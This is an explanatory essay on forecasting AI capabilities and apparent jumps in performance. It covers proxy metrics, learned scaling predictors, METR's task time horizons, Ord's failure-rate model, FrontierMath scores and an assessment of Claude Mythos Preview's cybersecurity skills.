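A developer choosing between two training recipes only needs to know which will do better, so errors that affect both recipes alike don't matter. Forecasts of 60 and 50 per cent are far off if the true scores are 40 and 35, but they still rank the recipes correctly. Lourie and colleagues make a similar distinction between improving a model and predicting its abilities. When the training data is fixed, models with equal loss have similar abilities, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, even if nobody knows at what loss an ability will appear.

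That shortcut fails when the choice is between sets of training data. DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, addresses this case. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a controlled comparison of 25 training datasets, with models of 14 smaller sizes trained on each. The task is to use the small models to predict how billion-parameter models trained on the same datasets will rank. Magnusson and colleagues found that metrics based on the probability of the correct answer could predict this ranking with 0.01 per cent of the target models' compute. Continuous metrics are thus clearly useful for choosing data, regardless of how well they forecast jumps.

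Patel and colleagues try to get more information out of a model that cannot yet solve a task. They give it an expert's solution one token at a time and record how well it predicts each next token. A model that fails to find a solution may still assign high probability to its crucial steps. The researchers use these predictions to calculate 80 statistics, which they call proxy metrics. One example is how often the expert's token is the model's top prediction, with extra weight on rare tokens.

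In one experiment, they ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They used four benchmarks to learn how to weight the statistics and tested the result on the other two, for every possible split. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, against 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text. The best single statistic reached 0.54 and a combination of three reached 0.78. On DataDecide, their metrics ranked the 25 bodies of text as accurately as direct testing of small models did, with about a ten-thousandth of the compute.

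The first experiment compares finished models, so it does not forecast what a larger one will do. Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of a training run to forecast later ones with up to 18 times the compute. Their accuracy forecasts had roughly half the error of existing methods.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a small neural network, NeuNeu, instead of a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs from DataDecide, with accuracy on 66 tasks at many points in each run. Given the accuracies from the first 20 per cent of a new run and the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of text, NeuNeu predicts the accuracies for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted separately to each task, even though only the curve received the true future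 loss. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the curve.

NeuNeu also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the later scores contained 77.6 per cent. It worked on models much larger than those in its training data, including one with 12 billion parameters, and on tasks that were not in that data.

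NeuNeu could miss a jump and still have an average error of two points. Suppose a score stays at 25 per cent for the first nine of ten checkpoints and then jumps to 45. A forecast of 25 throughout would miss the jump, but its average error would be only two points. To test whether a method can predict jumps, researchers would have to score it separately on tasks where performance starts at chance and later rises. NeuNeu also works only after a fifth of the run is complete, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run but not whether to start one.

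### Wei's challenge

In a 2023 blog post, Wei accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict a threshold score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei proposed testing this by using the accuracy and loss of several small models to predict a large model's loss and convert it into a score on exact match or multiple choice. Wei also asked how accurately such a method could predict when an ability will emerge.

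Researchers have largely succeeded in using smaller models to predict performance on open-ended tasks that small models occasionally solve. OpenAI forecast most of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, and PassUntil used the loss, almost as Wei describes, to estimate performance on the hardest questions. This suggests that some of the abilities that looked unpredictable in 2022 were predictable.

Jumps are much harder to predict on multiple-choice tests where every small model is at chance. Snell and colleagues have the best record, predicting jumps two to four times ahead in compute, and they did it by finetuning the models rather than by finding a smoother way to score them. In tests of NeuNeu, adding the average loss to past accuracies did not improve predictions. About 90 per cent of NeuNeu's improvement over the S-shaped curve came from taking past accuracies as input and dropping the fixed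 formula, and the rest came from using the probabilities of individual tokens. But past accuracies are of little use while a score is flat. The proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues come closest to what Wei asked for, since they follow smooth power laws during training and predict accuracy better than loss does. They still need to be tested on abilities that are absent when the forecast is made.

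All these methods also require someone to choose the task in advance. PassUntil needs questions with checkable answers, finetuning needs examples, often a few hundred, and the proxy metrics need expert solutions. Wei notes that nobody has tested language models on every possible task, so the full range of abilities that have already emerged is unknown. A developer worried about a particular danger can build a test for it and may get some warning, but none of these methods would reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

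Researchers have made more progress in forecasting how often an existing model will do something harmful. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who measure how likely a model is to give a harmful response to each of a small sample of queries. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate the risk to as many as 1,000 times more queries. Their examples include help with making dangerous chemicals. A developer can use this method to estimate what may happen when many more people use a model, but not what a larger model will be able to do. Barez and colleagues consider methods for forecasting new safety-relevant abilities underdeveloped.

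## Which measure of an ability should count?

People who use a model and people who forecast its performance may need different scores. Wei argues from the user's side, with the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants only 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit would not help to test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Wei adds that researchers treat benchmarks as targets, so a score that rewarded near misses would draw effort towards producing them.

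Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting. They treat the choice of task and the choice of metric as separate decisions, and concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. They know of no study that measures whether people's judgements of a model's answers have thresholds. Using continuous metrics to forecast and choosing a metric to reflect human preferences conflict only if one score has to serve both purposes.

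The value of a near miss also varies between tasks. A translation with one wrong word is still useful, while a password with one wrong character is not. The number of attempts matters too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how OpenAI scores simulated attacks on computer networks. A model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10 per cent success rate passes 81 per cent of the time. This score suits an attacker who can keep trying. A company that lets a model pay 16 invoices needs all 16 to go right, which happens only 19 per cent of the time even with a 90 per cent success rate. The same series of models would therefore cross the attacker's threshold much earlier than the company's.

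### A hundred steps in a row

The computer scientist Boaz Barak tried to reconcile the two sides in a December 2023 post on Windows on Theory about whether emergent abilities are fundamental, a mirage or both. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves disappear under another metric but argues that not all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a long series of steps right, and one mistake can throw off everything after it. The chance of completing such a task is the product of the chances of getting each step right, whichever metric a researcher prefers. Barak concludes that even researchers who can precisely forecast a model's loss may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

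The effect is large for agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking many actions in sequence. The table gives the chance that an agent completes a task if the steps are independent and all must succeed.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | About 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

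When an agent's reliability on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the gain is less than one percentage point, and nothing inside the model has to change abruptly. But someone who gives the agent 100-step tasks and redoes the failures by hand would redo about 10 in every 100 instead of 63. This jump in usefulness is real, and scoring each step instead of the whole task doesn't remove it.

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and corrects none. If models learn to check their work within a narrow range of scale, the jump in completion rate does have a cause inside the model. Researchers cannot tell from completion rates alone whether models are making fewer errors or correcting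 more of them, so they would have to count errors and repairs at each step.

### Turning pass or fail into a trend

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, gets a gradual measure out of pass-or-fail results by using tasks of very different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR times experts on each task, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits the curve

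ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted to the model's results. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the 228 software tasks that METR used until May 2026 and puts GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had added tasks that take humans far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

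In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for data of this kind, a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. If T is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/T).

This is the calculation in the table above, with minutes of human work in place of steps. It implies that a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. For a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, those lengths are 13 hours for 80 per cent success and 35 minutes for 99 per cent.

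The formula also shows how a steady trend can look like a jump. As the horizon doubles from 5 hours to 10, 20, 40 and 80, success on 40-hour tasks rises from 0.4 per cent to 6, 25, 50 and 71. At METR's rate of doubling, the rise from 0.4 to 50 per cent takes less than 11 months. A benchmark of only 40-hour tasks would show a steep rise, while METR's mix of short and long tasks shows a steady trend for the same models.

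Ord's curve and METR's are hard to tell apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and the two curves give similar rankings of models and horizons of comparable size. They differ most on very long tasks. If the curves agree at 50 and 80 per cent success, Ord's gives a 0.1 per cent chance of success on a task ten times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, and METR's gives nearly 6 per cent.

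Nguyen and Fithian's results count against the simplest version of Ord's account. When an AI attempted the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases. A curve of the type METR uses predicts about 60 per cent if the attempts are independent. Failure therefore depends heavily on the particular task, not only on its length. A constant failure rate may describe the average over many tasks but not any single task. Because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, trying again helps less than the calculation for 16 independent attempts implies.

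### What a doubling is worth

Ability may grow unevenly even if METR's plot shows a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AIs and found that difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slightly better model could therefore have a much longer horizon within the 2-to-30-minute range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units, the way temperature has degrees Celsius. Without equal units, we can say which of two models is better at something, but not whether one improvement was bigger than another.

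Uncertainty in the measurements can also make progress look sudden. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. These estimates imply a doubling every two months, but METR had few tasks left long enough to test the newer model, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two estimates alone cannot show whether progress sped up.

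The long-run trend is less sensitive to how the human times are treated than the individual horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with different treatments of those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Taking account of failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts every horizon by the same factor, so it leaves the doubling time unchanged.

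The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Their time horizon is about three minutes and has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task with a clear specification and an automatic check, so a developer deciding what to delegate should give more weight to the internal figures.

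METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, which raise the same dispute about thresholds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Scored as pass or fail, the models showed no progress. On a graded scale, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The graded ratings may give early notice of a change that the count of useful designs would miss. Faisal notes that there are only a few such tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

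### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

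Scoring explains much of why the rise looks so sudden. FrontierMath gives no credit for a nearly complete solution, and Tier 4 problems were chosen for their difficulty, so many may come within reach at about the same time. If all the problems are equally long and success follows Ord's formula, a score of 5 per cent means that each problem is 4.3 times as long as the model's horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 15-fold in 14 months, which would raise the score to 82 per cent. A steady trend like METR's could therefore produce most of the rise. The estimate is rough, because the score would climb more slowly if the problems varied in difficulty.

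The remaining 16 points could come from the revision of the test or from faster progress in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI finds that AI progress has accelerated on three measures, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields with reinforcement learning, which works well where a computer can check the answers. This suggests that changes in training made the curve steeper. Two scores 14 months apart are not enough to judge the spacing of releases, because they would look the same whether the models in between improved in many small steps or one large one. Either way, models gained the ability to solve nearly all of a set of problems, when they had recently been able to solve almost none of them.

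### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, and described its hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI tested this claim by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

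The choice of measure had partly hidden this leap. Some commentators saw little difference between the two models because both scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks, but the gap was visible on newer, harder ones. One of these, ExploitBench, gives partial credit for each of 16 capabilities on the way to full control of a program, while another, ExploitGym, gives credit only for complete success. Epoch AI names both among the main sources of the leap, so the leap is unlikely to be an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

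The spacing of releases explains some of the leap. Epoch AI distinguishes the April model from an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills. Outsiders would have seen two smaller steps if Anthropic had released both. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos does not break the trend once we allow for its size and the time since earlier models, though the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break in itself. On that view, the leap is a real change in the model that came from an unusually large increase in scale.

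Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute are consistent with small gains on each step compounding into large gains on long tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model completed it in any of its ten. This difference is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks, because a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about a third of the time.

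The evidence for a leap is much weaker for finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so organizations were searching much harder than before. The count therefore reflects effort as well as ability, and Epoch AI cannot say how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

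Exploiting a software flaw has a threshold of its own, because a nearly working exploit does no damage. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox calls the model's arrival "a dangerous threshold effect". Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to patch software much faster. A model on the earlier trend would have reached Mythos's level about seven months later, so defenders had that much less time to prepare, even if the leap came entirely from a larger step in scale.
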